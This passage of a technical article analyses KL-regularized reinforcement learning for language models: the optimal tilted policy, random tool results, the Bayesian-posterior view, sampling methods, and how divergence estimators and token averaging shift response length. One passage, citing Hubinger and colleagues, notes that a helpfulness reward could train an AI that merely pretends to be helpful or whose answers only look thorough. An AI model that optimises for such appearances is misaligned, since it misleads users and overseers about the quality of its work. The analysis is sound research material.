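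The average change was largest at the beginning of a response, where the model chooses its approach, and rose again slightly near the end. The team links the later rise to changes in how the model formats its answer and when it stops. To test whether the changed tokens mattered, they inserted a small share of the trained model's choices into the original model's responses, which gradually recovered the gains from training. The reverse swap removed those gains. DAPO has no KL penalty, so reinforcement learning can produce concentrated changes without one.

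### Tools with random results

The formula for $\pi^*$ changes the probabilities of whole trajectories, which is valid only if the policy controls every choice in them. Zhang gives a minimal example where it fails. A model has one possible action, after which a fair coin sets the reward to 1 for heads or 0 for tails. Every policy takes the same action, so the divergence is zero and the expected reward is 0.5. The trajectory formula treats heads and tails as two trajectories. At $\beta=0.5$, it raises the probability of heads to 88% and gives the objective a maximum of 0.72, although no policy can influence the coin.

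The recursion can be corrected by treating the policy's choices and the environment's results separately. For an action $a$ in state $s$, with possible next states $s'$,

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

The first average uses the environment's actual, fixed probabilities, and only the second is exponential. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by $\exp((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta)$. In the coin example, this gives the correct value of 0.5. When every tool result is fully determined by what came before, the first average has only one term, and the recursion is the same as for plain text.

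The difference matters when an agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble. Suppose that submitting its current work earns 0.6 for certain, while another tool call earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. At $\beta=0.1$, the trajectory formula gives the gamble a value of 0.93 and favors it by a factor of 27. The correct recursion gives it a value of 0.5 and favors submitting by a factor of 2.7. When tools are unpredictable, the trajectory formula can therefore overstate how much the optimum favors extra steps, because it treats each random tool result as something the agent can choose.

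The error can also go the other way. Suppose a network cannot tell whether its answer is correct, and that stopping succeeds 60% of the time while checking first succeeds 80% of the time. If the network can change only how often it checks, the optimal odds of checking are $e^{0.2/\beta}$ times the reference's odds, a factor of 55 at $\beta=0.05$. The trajectory formula raises these odds by no more than a third, because it also makes correct unchecked answers more common, which this network cannot do.

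When results are random, total divergence is still limited by the gain in reward divided by $\beta$, because the proof only compares the optimal policy with the reference. The other limit, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the reference's success rate, can fail. Suppose the reference almost always uses a tool that succeeds 50% of the time, and once in a million attempts uses a tool that succeeds 60% of the time. The reference succeeds about 50% of the time, so the limit would be 0.69 nats. At $\beta=0.001$, the optimal policy switches to the better tool, with a divergence of 13.8 nats. In text generation, the optimal policy could have stayed within the limit by making the successful half of the reference's usual responses more likely.

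When environment probabilities stay fixed, the chain rule also splits the gap between a policy's score and the maximum into one term per decision. Each term is the policy's divergence from the optimal policy at that decision, weighted by how often the policy reaches it, so mistakes on the policy's usual path lower the score most. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) applies this result to agents, with a discount on later decisions.

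Mu and colleagues tested this on simple web tasks for which they could compute the optimal policy exactly. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model and then reversed the order of the fields in its description of each page, which left the optimal decisions unchanged. The model's most probable action changed in 52% of states. The score it lost through its decisions rose from 0.015 to 0.484, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%.

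## The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis and then renormalizes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the training objective is best understood this way. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest member.

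If one text has the highest reward, a policy that maximizes reward without a KL penalty always produces that text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They therefore see the KL penalty as more than a safeguard against bad rewards, because it supplies the prior that the reward updates.

### Reward as the probability of an event

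The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ can exceed 1, so it isn't yet a probability. Subtracting the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ fixes this. We can then define a fictitious event $O$, usually called optimality, with probability

$$P(O\mid y)=\exp\left(\frac{r(y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

One way to picture the event is a judge who always accepts a text with the highest reward and accepts other texts less often. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a text, given that the judge accepted it:

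$$P(y\mid O)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(O\mid y)}{P(O)}=\pi^*(y)$$

The subtracted constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the example with three responses and $\beta=0.5$, the judge accepts both correct responses every time and the wrong one with probability $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. It accepts 48% of the responses sampled from the reference. The wrong response makes up 17% of those accepted, which is its probability under the optimal policy.

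The event comes from control as inference, an older framework for planning and robotics. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews its history under several names, including Kalman duality and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In Levine's version, every time step has an optimality event whose probability is the exponential of that step's reward. Planning then means assuming that all the events occurred and inferring which actions led to them. With a terminal reward, only the last event affects this inference.

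Levine starts from a uniform prior over actions and notes that any other prior can be included in the reward. For text, a uniform prior over tokens gives the entropy-bonus objective, under which nearly all the probability falls on sequences at the length limit. Korbak and colleagues use a language model as the prior instead. The same update therefore produces texts of very different lengths depending on the prior, even when every text earns the same reward.

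The event also gives the soft value a simple meaning. If the reference completes a prefix $s$, the judge accepts the result with probability $P(O\mid s)=e^{(V(s)-r_{\max})/\beta}$. The optimal next-token probability is then Bayes' rule for a single token:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(O\mid sa)}{P(O\mid s)}$$

A token that raises the soft value is therefore one that raises the chance of acceptance.

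### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference usually works by maximizing a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. For any policy $\pi$ within the reference's support,

$$\log P(O)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(O\mid y)}{\pi(y)}\right]\ge\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(O\mid y)}{\pi(y)}\right]=\frac{J(\pi)-r_{\max}}{\beta}$$

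The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right side is the evidence lower bound. Apart from the constants $r_{\max}$ and $\beta$, it is the training objective, so the same policies maximize both.

The gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, by the identity used to derive $\pi^*$. In the three-response example, this gap is 0.47 nats for the reference model and zero for the optimal policy.

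### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues separate modelling, which is choosing a target distribution, from inference, which is approximating it. Reinforcement learning tends to combine the two. Developers may choose a target that doesn't match what people want, or they may choose a good target and train a model that doesn't approximate it well. If a trained model's responses are too short, developers would need to change the reward or reference in the first case and improve the training in the second.

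Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a chatbot must never curse, the target could assign zero probability to every text that contains a curse word and keep the reference's relative probabilities for the rest. Another way to approximate a target is generative distributional control, which trains a model to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, the reverse of the divergence in variational inference, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues report that its results are comparable, and conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it approaches a target distribution rather than because it maximizes reward. Their comparison supports the importance of having a target, but it doesn't show that $\pi^*$ is the best one.

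A developer can also sample from the target without training the language model. The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which a program draws a text from the reference, accepts it with probability $P(O\mid y)$, and otherwise tries again. The accepted texts follow $\pi^*$ exactly. This method takes about two attempts per accepted text in the three-response example, and about 100 when the reference success rate is 1% and $\beta=0.1$.

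Markov chain Monte Carlo, another family of sampling methods, moves from one text to another. In a simple version, the program draws a new text from the reference and moves to it with probability $\min(1,e^{(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})/\beta})$. Over many steps, the texts it visits follow $\pi^*$. Neither acceptance rule includes the length of the text, and texts with equal reward have the same chance of acceptance.

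*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) notes that statisticians have long studied how to sample from such targets, but that learning the target from feedback, when the reward is initially unknown, has received much less attention. Long trajectories can make this learning harder. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) studies small decision problems with discounted rewards. Coming within a small error $\epsilon<\beta$ of the optimum takes roughly $H^3/(\epsilon\beta)$ samples, up to a constant factor, where the effective horizon $H$ is the number of steps ahead that rewards still matter. Earlier guarantees grew with $H^5$, and Liu proves that no algorithm can improve on the new rate when $\epsilon$ is small enough. Doubling the horizon therefore requires about eight times as many samples. This result describes how hard the posterior is to find, not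 whether it favors short trajectories.

### Sampling an agent's posterior without training it

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the sampling approach to agents whose parameters are private. The method, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, runs several copies of an agent in parallel. At selected steps, a separate network estimates how promising each partial trajectory is. The program discards some of the less promising trajectories and duplicates some of the better ones before the agent continues. It multiplies each trajectory's weight by $e^{(V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{old}})/\beta}$, the same factor that appears in the formula for the optimal next token.

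They tested the method on simulated shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting (TextCraft). The table gives the scores with GPT-5.1 as the agent. Best-of-15 runs 15 independent trajectories and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Environment | One trajectory | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo, 15 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
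| TextCraft | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the method did worse on TextCraft because GPT-5.1 was already strong there. The model's short, confident trajectories gave the value network little variety to learn from, so the program sometimes discarded good attempts. In a separate comparison on SciWorld, the method with a 3-billion-parameter model and 25 trajectories scored higher than the same model trained with GRPO.

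These scores show that the method can find good trajectories, but they don't measure how closely its samples follow $\pi^*$. The samples converge to the posterior only as the number of trajectories grows, and Hwang and colleagues used 15 in most tests. They scored the best trajectory of each set instead of a random draw from the weighted set. They also trained the value network to predict average future reward, which only approximates the soft value.

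### A prior over lengths

The reference model supplies a prior probability for every length, and the length formula is Bayes' rule applied to it. For long and short responses,

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}\times\frac{P(O\mid\text{long})}{P(O\mid\text{short})}$$

The last ratio is the Bayes factor. If long and short responses are equally likely to pass, it equals 1 and the prior odds don't change.

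In the earlier example, where long responses succeeded 60% of the time and short ones 20%, the Bayes factor at $\beta=0.5$ is 2.1. With a pass-or-fail reward, the Bayes factor cannot exceed the ratio of the two success rates, which is 3 here. This limit matters most for very rare behavior. Suppose the reference takes a long route once in a million attempts. If that route always succeeds and the usual one succeeds half the time, the optimal policy takes the long route at most about twice in a million attempts. If the usual route succeeds only once in a million, the optimal policy can take the long route about half the time.

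Evidence can be correlated with length even when the reward isn't designed to depend on length. Suppose that, in the example of the chatbot that must never curse, each token sampled from the reference has a 0.1% chance of being a curse word. A 100-token response then has no curse words about 90% of the time, and a 1,000-token response about 37% of the time. Removing every response with a curse word therefore raises the odds of the shorter response relative to the longer one by a factor of about 2.5. The reward causes this shift because longer responses have more chances to break the rule.

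Whether the optimal policy is biased toward short responses depends on the standard of comparison. When rewards are equal, it has no bias relative to the reference model, but it can be biased relative to another standard, such as indifference among equally rewarded trajectories, which can be defined in several ways. The table applies three standards to the earlier example, in which the reference writes either a fixed one-word reply or one of $2^{100}$ equally likely paragraphs.

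| Standard | One-word reply | Some paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model's probabilities | 10% | 90% |
| Every text equally likely | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| Each length equally likely | 50% | 50% |

The optimal policy writes a paragraph 90% of the time, so it is slightly biased toward the short reply by the second standard and clearly biased toward the long one by the third. MARA, which changes the reward to equalize good responses, uses the second standard for responses above its threshold. None of these standards follows from the reward, so a developer who wants a particular length has to choose a standard or include length in the reward.

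The reference's own length distribution may also be undesirable. If earlier training made the reference verbose, and shorter responses are not more often correct, the optimal policy under a reward for correctness alone will be no more concise, because the posterior preserves the prior's bias.

### Is a distribution the right target?

Some alignment researchers reject the idea that a model should match a distribution at all. They argue that when a user wants one answer, the model should give the one it considers best, because choosing at random has no benefit. If a developer wants ten different solutions, the reward can favor variety directly, for example by scoring each attempt on whether it succeeds where the previous ones failed. These researchers see no reason why the proportions in web text should be right for this purpose.

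Korbak and colleagues concede that for tasks such as translation, users may care only about the best output. But they point out that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable text is often poor. The objection that users want only the best output is strongest when the reward is reliable, because the posterior still includes wrong answers that a program could recognize. A very weak KL penalty removes most of this disadvantage. The remaining choice is between equally good answers, and wanting the best answer doesn't determine whether it should be short or long.

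A better reason to stay near the reference is that people cannot fully trust the reward. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that developers can never be certain they have the right reward, and that human-written text contains much information about human preferences that no reward captures. Staying near this text could keep a model's behavior understandable. Skeptics of the Bayesian reading accept a weaker version of this argument, in which the penalty is a temporary measure that keeps the policy exploring and changing slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

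The prior gives less protection against reward model errors when the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is smaller. If a reward model mistakenly gives long responses an extra 0.1, the mistake multiplies their odds by about 7 at $\beta=0.05$. At $\beta=0.001$ the factor is $e^{100}$, which is enough to outweigh almost any prior.

The training algorithm might also provide this protection without an explicit penalty. PPO limits how far the policy moves in each update, and a developer can stop training once the policy has diverged by a chosen amount. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) cite a supporting experiment by Gao and colleagues. At the same divergence from the reference, an explicit penalty increased the score from an imperfect reward model but not the score from the model that stood in for true preferences. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the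 choice between an explicit and an implicit constraint may matter little in practice, although they doubt that the formal posterior result holds for an implicit one. A limit on each update doesn't determine where a long run ends, so it doesn't tie the final length distribution to a fixed prior.

### Agents that act on an environment

The Bayesian reading has a different problem when a model queries a search engine or talks to a person, because part of the trajectory then comes from outside the model. Conditioning on a good outcome changes beliefs about everything that led to it, including luck, which is why the trajectory formula fails in the coin-flip example. Levine describes the resulting policies as optimistic and risk-seeking.

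Levine's remedy leads to the corrected recursion for random tools. The remedy is still variational inference, because it finds the distribution closest to the posterior among those that leave the environment's probabilities unchanged, but the match is no longer exact.

For *Agentic Monte Carlo*, the distinction depends on whether the environment can be run again. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the prior. In a simulator, their program can select for good luck by running several trajectories and discarding the unlucky ones. An agent that makes a real purchase or sends a real message usually has only one attempt and can't discard it after seeing the result, so the trajectory posterior overstates what the agent can achieve.

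### Training as conditioning a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world. A prompt conditions the prediction on text that has already appeared. Reinforcement learning could condition it on a less direct fact, such as "this text satisfies the following criterion". For example, a reward of 1 for images that contain a cat would make the model predict images given that they contain a cat.

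They call a stronger version of this idea the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. It holds that the trained model works as a predictor under some condition, rather than as an agent that pursues reward. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Training might, for example, take the machinery the model uses to predict goal-directed people and adapt it to choose the model's own actions. Korbak also separates the hypothesis, which is about the networks that training produces, from the mathematical result that the objective's optimum is a conditioned version of the reference model.

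If the hypothesis holds, a change in length after training is a kind of inference. If correct answers contain checks more often than other answers under the prior, conditioning only on correctness makes checks more likely. But a reward can be consistent with several conditions. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness fits both text from a helpful AI and text from an AI that pretends to be helpful. If human raters prefer detailed answers, training on their scores could produce answers with more useful detail or answers that only look thorough, and both would be longer.

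### The strength of the evidence is a choice

In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines how strongly the data support each hypothesis. Here the developer sets that strength by choosing $\beta$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood and $\pi^*$ a generalized Bayesian posterior. Hubinger and colleagues describe a weak KL penalty as a large update, and the limit of no penalty as an infinite update that treats the reward as absolute truth.

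They also suggest making the update meaningful by having a rater estimate the probability $q$ that a text has some property and setting the reward to $\log q$. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy is then exactly the reference conditioned on that property. At $\beta=0.5$, the factor multiplying each text's reference probability becomes $q^2$, as if two independent raters had each confirmed the property. At $\beta=0.01$, it becomes $q^{100}$, which favors a text with a 99% chance of having the property over one with a 90% chance by about 14,000 to 1.

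Suppose a program checks answers, and its verdict is right 99% of the time, whether it reports a pass or a failure. An answer that passes is then 99 times as likely to be correct as one that fails, so conditioning on correctness would require $e^{1/\beta}=99$, or $\beta\approx 0.22$. *Tulu 3* reports $\beta=0.05$ for checkable answers, which favors a pass over a failure by about 500 million to 1. The checker's reliability doesn't justify such a value, though developers may have other good reasons to choose it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view currently offers little guidance on how to set $\beta$.

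*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a related objection to the word "posterior", because the distribution generally doesn't match an agent's belief about which action is best. In the paper's example, one action gives a known reward of 1, another gives either 2 or −2 with equal probability, and all the others give slightly less than 1. The agent could learn the second action's reward by trying it once. With ten actions, a uniform prior and $\beta=1$, the exponential formula gives that action a probability of about 4%, although it has a 50% chance of being the best. This is because the formula uses the action's average reward of 0 and leaves out the value of learning its actual reward. Similarly, an optimal policy that runs an extra test 4% of the time doesn't imply a 4% belief that the test is worthwhile.

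### Training that stops short of the posterior

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO, GRPO and similar methods optimize approximations of the KL-regularized objective. Real runs also end after a limited number of updates. Hubinger and colleagues consider mode collapse, in which a trained model settles on one successful kind of answer and neglects equally good ones, a systematic departure from the posterior. But GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the posterior itself can have little variety. A change in the odds between equally rewarded responses is therefore stronger evidence than low variety that training missed its target.

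Korbak and colleagues mention another pattern that their account does not explain. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the average reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference. The formula for $\pi^*$ may partly explain this. When the penalty is strong, the optimal policy's gain in reward is approximately $\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward under the reference, and its divergence is approximately $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain is therefore about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A policy partway through training would show the same pattern if it passed near the posteriors for successively weaker penalties. But the pattern involves only reward and divergence, so a policy could follow it closely and still have a different length distribution from all of those posteriors.

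## How training implementations change the treatment of length

The tilted distribution maximizes one particular objective, and training moves the policy toward it only while following that objective's gradient. Training code often follows a somewhat different gradient because it takes less compute or is less noisy. Some of these changes alter the policy at which training would settle, while others alter only the path to it. Several affect long responses differently from short ones because the KL penalty is a sum with one term per token.

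### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Policy-gradient algorithms raise or lower the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to a coefficient. PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, so it becomes part of this coefficient. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term and differentiates it token by token.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, write out what the penalty contributes to the coefficient in each case. Let $\rho_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$ between the trained policy and the reference. The contributions to the coefficient of token $t$ are

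$$\text{sequence-level: } -\beta\sum_{m=t}^{T}\rho_m\qquad\qquad\text{token-level: } -\beta\,\rho_t$$

The sequence-level version is the exact gradient of the KL penalty. It includes the divergence at every later token, because the choice of token $t$ affects which later tokens the policy generates. The token-level version includes only the divergence at token $t$.

This changes the incentive to stop. Suppose a policy drifts from the reference by 0.01 nats per token, and continuing would add 1,000 tokens. At $\beta=0.05$, the sequence-level gradient lowers the coefficient for continuing by 0.5 on average, which is half the range of a pass-or-fail reward. It doesn't lower the coefficient for the stop token this way, because no tokens follow it. The token-level gradient leaves out this reduction, so it removes the incentive to stop early to avoid later drift, although it still pulls the probability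 of stopping toward the reference's.

The token-level gradient also has a different target. If a policy can set its next-token probabilities freely at every prefix $s$, training settles where

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^{\pi}(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the trained policy completes the response after token $a$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the same form, but uses the soft value in place of $Q^{\pi}$, which also subtracts future penalties. When every completion earns the same reward, both rules reduce to the reference distribution, so neither changes the length distribution.

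When rewards differ, the two rules can shift the odds of continuing in opposite directions. Suppose that stopping now earns 0.7, and that continuing leads to one more choice, which earns 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The reference chooses correctly 1% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, both rules raise this success rate to 99.6%, with a penalty of 0.46. The soft value of continuing is therefore 0.54, and the optimal policy divides the reference's odds of continuing by 5. The token-level rule uses the expected reward of 0.996 without subtracting the penalty, and multiplies the same odds by 19.

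The gap widens over many steps. In the earlier example, where the reference gets each of 500 consecutive steps right 90% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ almost never finishes the task. The token-level rule finishes 99.7% of the time, with a divergence of 53 nats. Its reward minus its penalty is about −4.3, far worse than the reference's score of roughly zero. A training run that started from the reference would be very unlikely to reach this policy, since the reference succeeds about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. But the example shows that the token-level penalty does not limit total divergence the way the sequence-level penalty does.

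### Three estimates of the divergence

Computing the divergence exactly at each token requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary under both models, so most code estimates it from the sampled token. The three common estimates come from a blog post by John Schulman. With $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token, they are

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w$$

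Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the divergence on average, and $k_3$ is often less noisy. GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, but Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating an estimate that is correct on average does not generally give the correct gradient. The code differentiates the estimate for each sampled token but ignores how changing the policy would affect which tokens it samples.

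| Estimate and placement | Average effect on training | Where training settles |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Exact gradient of the penalty | $\pi^*$ |
| $k_1$ in the loss | None | Same as with no penalty |
| $k_2$ in the loss, per token | Pulls each token toward the reference and ignores later divergence | The token-level rule above |
| $k_3$ in the loss, per token | As for $k_2$, but with the divergence in the opposite direction | A token-level rule without the exponential |

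*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that $k_2$ in the loss has the same gradient as $k_1$ in the reward when the current policy generates the samples. The proof treats the whole response as one action, so it applies if the code adds up a response's log-ratios and then squares the total. If the code squares each token's log-ratio separately, the products of different tokens' log-ratios disappear, and later divergence no longer influences earlier choices.

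For a single choice, training with $k_3$ in the loss follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, the policy approached the optimum for that penalty, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, instead of $\pi^*$. Both optima preserve the odds between equally rewarded responses, but they can give rare successes very different probabilities. If the reference succeeds once in a million attempts and $\beta=0.1$, $\pi^*$ succeeds about 2% of the time and the other optimum about 90%.

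According to Liu and colleagues, a token's coefficient in the penalty is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with the exact gradient and $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ with $k_3$ in the loss. These are 6.9 and 0.999 for a token that has become 1,000 times as probable as under the reference, and −6.9 and −999 for one that has become 1,000 times less probable. With $k_3$, the penalty is therefore weak when the policy adopts steps that are unlikely under the reference, but strong when it gives up steps that are common under it.

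Those common steps include common mistakes, which matter more in long tasks. In the 50-step version of the earlier task, training with GRPO's penalty at $\beta=0.1$ settles on a policy with an error rate of roughly 1% per step. This policy completes the task about 55% of the time, compared with 99% for $\pi^*$. At $\beta=0.001$ the error rate falls to about 0.01% per step, but over 5,000 steps about half of all attempts would still fail, whereas $\pi^*$ would almost always succeed. GRPO's penalty thus favors routes with fewer chances for error, though it hardly discourages routes that are merely unusual.

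Experiments differ on which version works best. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared four combinations of estimate and placement, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, were trained on mathematics with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. Training was unstable at several values of $\beta$ with $k_1$ in the loss, and it collapsed with $k_3$ in the reward. GRPO's choice, $k_3$ in the loss, trained steadily but did worse than $k_1$ in the reward. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions, in relative terms, with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss.

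Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level penalty for reasoning and agents. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, its average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 10.6% with WARP, a method with a sequence-level penalty, and 31.2% with GRPO. This comparison is weaker evidence about the penalty because the two methods also differ in other ways. Still, the sum in the sequence-level coefficient becomes noisier as responses get longer, so the exact gradient could be the better choice only for short responses.

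The direction of the divergence may matter too. When Zhang and Ba computed the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and estimated the rest, penalizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ gave 42.3% accuracy and penalizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gave 36.4%. Adding a form of entropy bonus to the second version closed the gap. These accuracy results don't show the effect on length, because a policy can become more accurate by writing either more or less.

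### Summing or averaging over tokens

Some developers average the penalty over a response's tokens to avoid a bias against long responses. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains small models to answer questions in various languages from English documents, with a larger teacher model as the reference. Its appendix argues for averaging on the grounds that a summed penalty has an effective strength of $\beta L$ for a response of $L$ tokens, and so can "undesirably favor shorter outputs".

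The summed penalty is $L$ times the average per-token penalty, but this produces a bias toward short outputs only if the average stays the same as responses get longer. That happens when a policy unavoidably drifts from the reference at every token. At the exact optimum, two responses with the same reward have the same total penalty, so the longer one has a smaller average. The appendix derives the tilted distribution, which has no length term, as the optimum for a summed penalty.

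Averaging, by contrast, does put length into the optimum. Suppose the objective divides each response's log-ratio by its length $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\frac{\beta}{T(y)}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

We can maximize this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$$r(y)-\frac{\beta}{T(y)}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

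and therefore

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{T(y)\,(r(y)-\lambda)}{\beta}-1\right)$$

Length now multiplies the reward in the exponent. Compared with a short response that has the same reward, a long response gains more probability if that reward is above $\lambda$ and loses more if it is below.

Suppose a response has either 100 or 400 tokens and is either correct, earning a reward of 1, or wrong, earning 0. The reference is equally likely to produce each of the four combinations. The table compares a summed penalty at $\beta=0.2$ with an averaged penalty at $\beta=50$, which is 0.2 times the reference's mean length of 250 tokens.

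| Response | Reference | Optimum, summed penalty | Optimum, averaged penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 25% | 49.7% | 15.9% |
| Short, wrong | 25% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Long, correct | 25% | 49.7% | 81.9% |
| Long, wrong | 25% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The summed penalty keeps the two kinds of correct response equally likely, while the averaged penalty makes the long one five times as likely as the short one. Weakening the averaged penalty doesn't remove this imbalance, since the long correct response still has a probability of 84% as $\beta$ approaches zero.

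The averaged penalty favors long responses even when all rewards are equal. With equal rewards in the same example, the optimal policy would write a long response 74% of the time at any $\beta$. Making short responses rarer gives them negative log-ratios and gives long responses positive ones. The objective divides each log-ratio by the response's length, so the negative log-ratios shrink less than the positive ones, and the average penalty can fall below zero.

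*Distill Where the Student Goes* avoids this problem by averaging the full next-token divergences, which are never negative. With equal rewards, copying the reference is then optimal. But padding can still dilute the penalty. If a policy needs 5 nats of divergence to reach a correct answer, the penalty is $0.05\beta$ for a response of 100 tokens. Adding 900 tokens that copy the reference lowers it to $0.005\beta$.

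A policy will learn to pad its responses only if the gradient includes the effect of its choices on length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* omits that part of the gradient because it is noisy, and in practice estimates each divergence with $k_3$. Its training therefore pulls each token toward the teacher with strength $\beta/T$. The pull per token is weaker in longer responses, but the penalty does not directly train the policy to write them.

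GRPO's standard formula divides each response's reward term by its length. Suppose that, after subtracting the group's average reward, correct responses have a coefficient of 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. Each token of a 100-token correct response is then encouraged four times as strongly as a token of a 400-token correct response. Likewise, each token of a 400-token wrong response is discouraged a quarter as strongly as a token of a 100-token wrong response. This pushes correct responses to become shorter and wrong ones longer, an effect that is absent from the closed-form optimal policy.

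Dividing by length can be harmless, however, if the penalty is in the reward. At $\pi^*$, every response has the same net return, which is its reward minus its penalty. If training applies one coefficient to the whole response, equal to its net return minus the average, then every coefficient is zero at $\pi^*$. Dividing by length leaves these coefficients at zero, so $\pi^*$ remains the target and only the path to it changes.

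### Length weights in regression

The same reasoning explains a result for methods that fit the net-return equation directly. These methods minimize the square of a residual, the amount by which a response violates the equation:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-r(y)+\beta\log Z$$

Zhang proves that multiplying each squared residual by a positive weight, such as $1/T$, does not change the target $\pi^*$. The weighted total is zero only when every residual is zero, which happens only at $\pi^*$.

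The weights do matter if the network can't represent $\pi^*$. With a weight of $1/T$, a 100-token response contributes ten times as much to the loss as a 1,000-token response with the same residual. Such a network would then fit the short responses more closely and the long ones less closely.

Zhang also points out that averaging the log-ratio inside the residual changes the equation. The new solution is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{T(r(y)-c)/\beta}$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This resembles the optimum for an averaged penalty but lacks the −1 in the exponent, so unlike that optimum, it returns the reference when all rewards are equal. When rewards differ, it still tilts long responses more steeply. In the table's example, the long correct response would have probability 64% and the short correct one 32%.

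To stop long responses from dominating the loss, a developer can divide the squared residual by response length, but not the log-ratio inside it.

### Targets for single tokens

Regression can also set a separate target for each next token. In the version that Zhang develops, the signal is the token's advantage, the amount by which the token changes the expected reward when the reference policy writes the rest. The method multiplies the token's reference probability by the exponential of its advantage divided by $\beta$, and then renormalizes at that prefix. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response gives

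$$\pi_{\text{tok}}(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\beta}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Z_t\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the reference's average reward and $Z_t$ is the normalizer for token $t$. Zhang notes that this matches the response-level target only if the sum of the $\log Z_t$ is the same for every response to the prompt.

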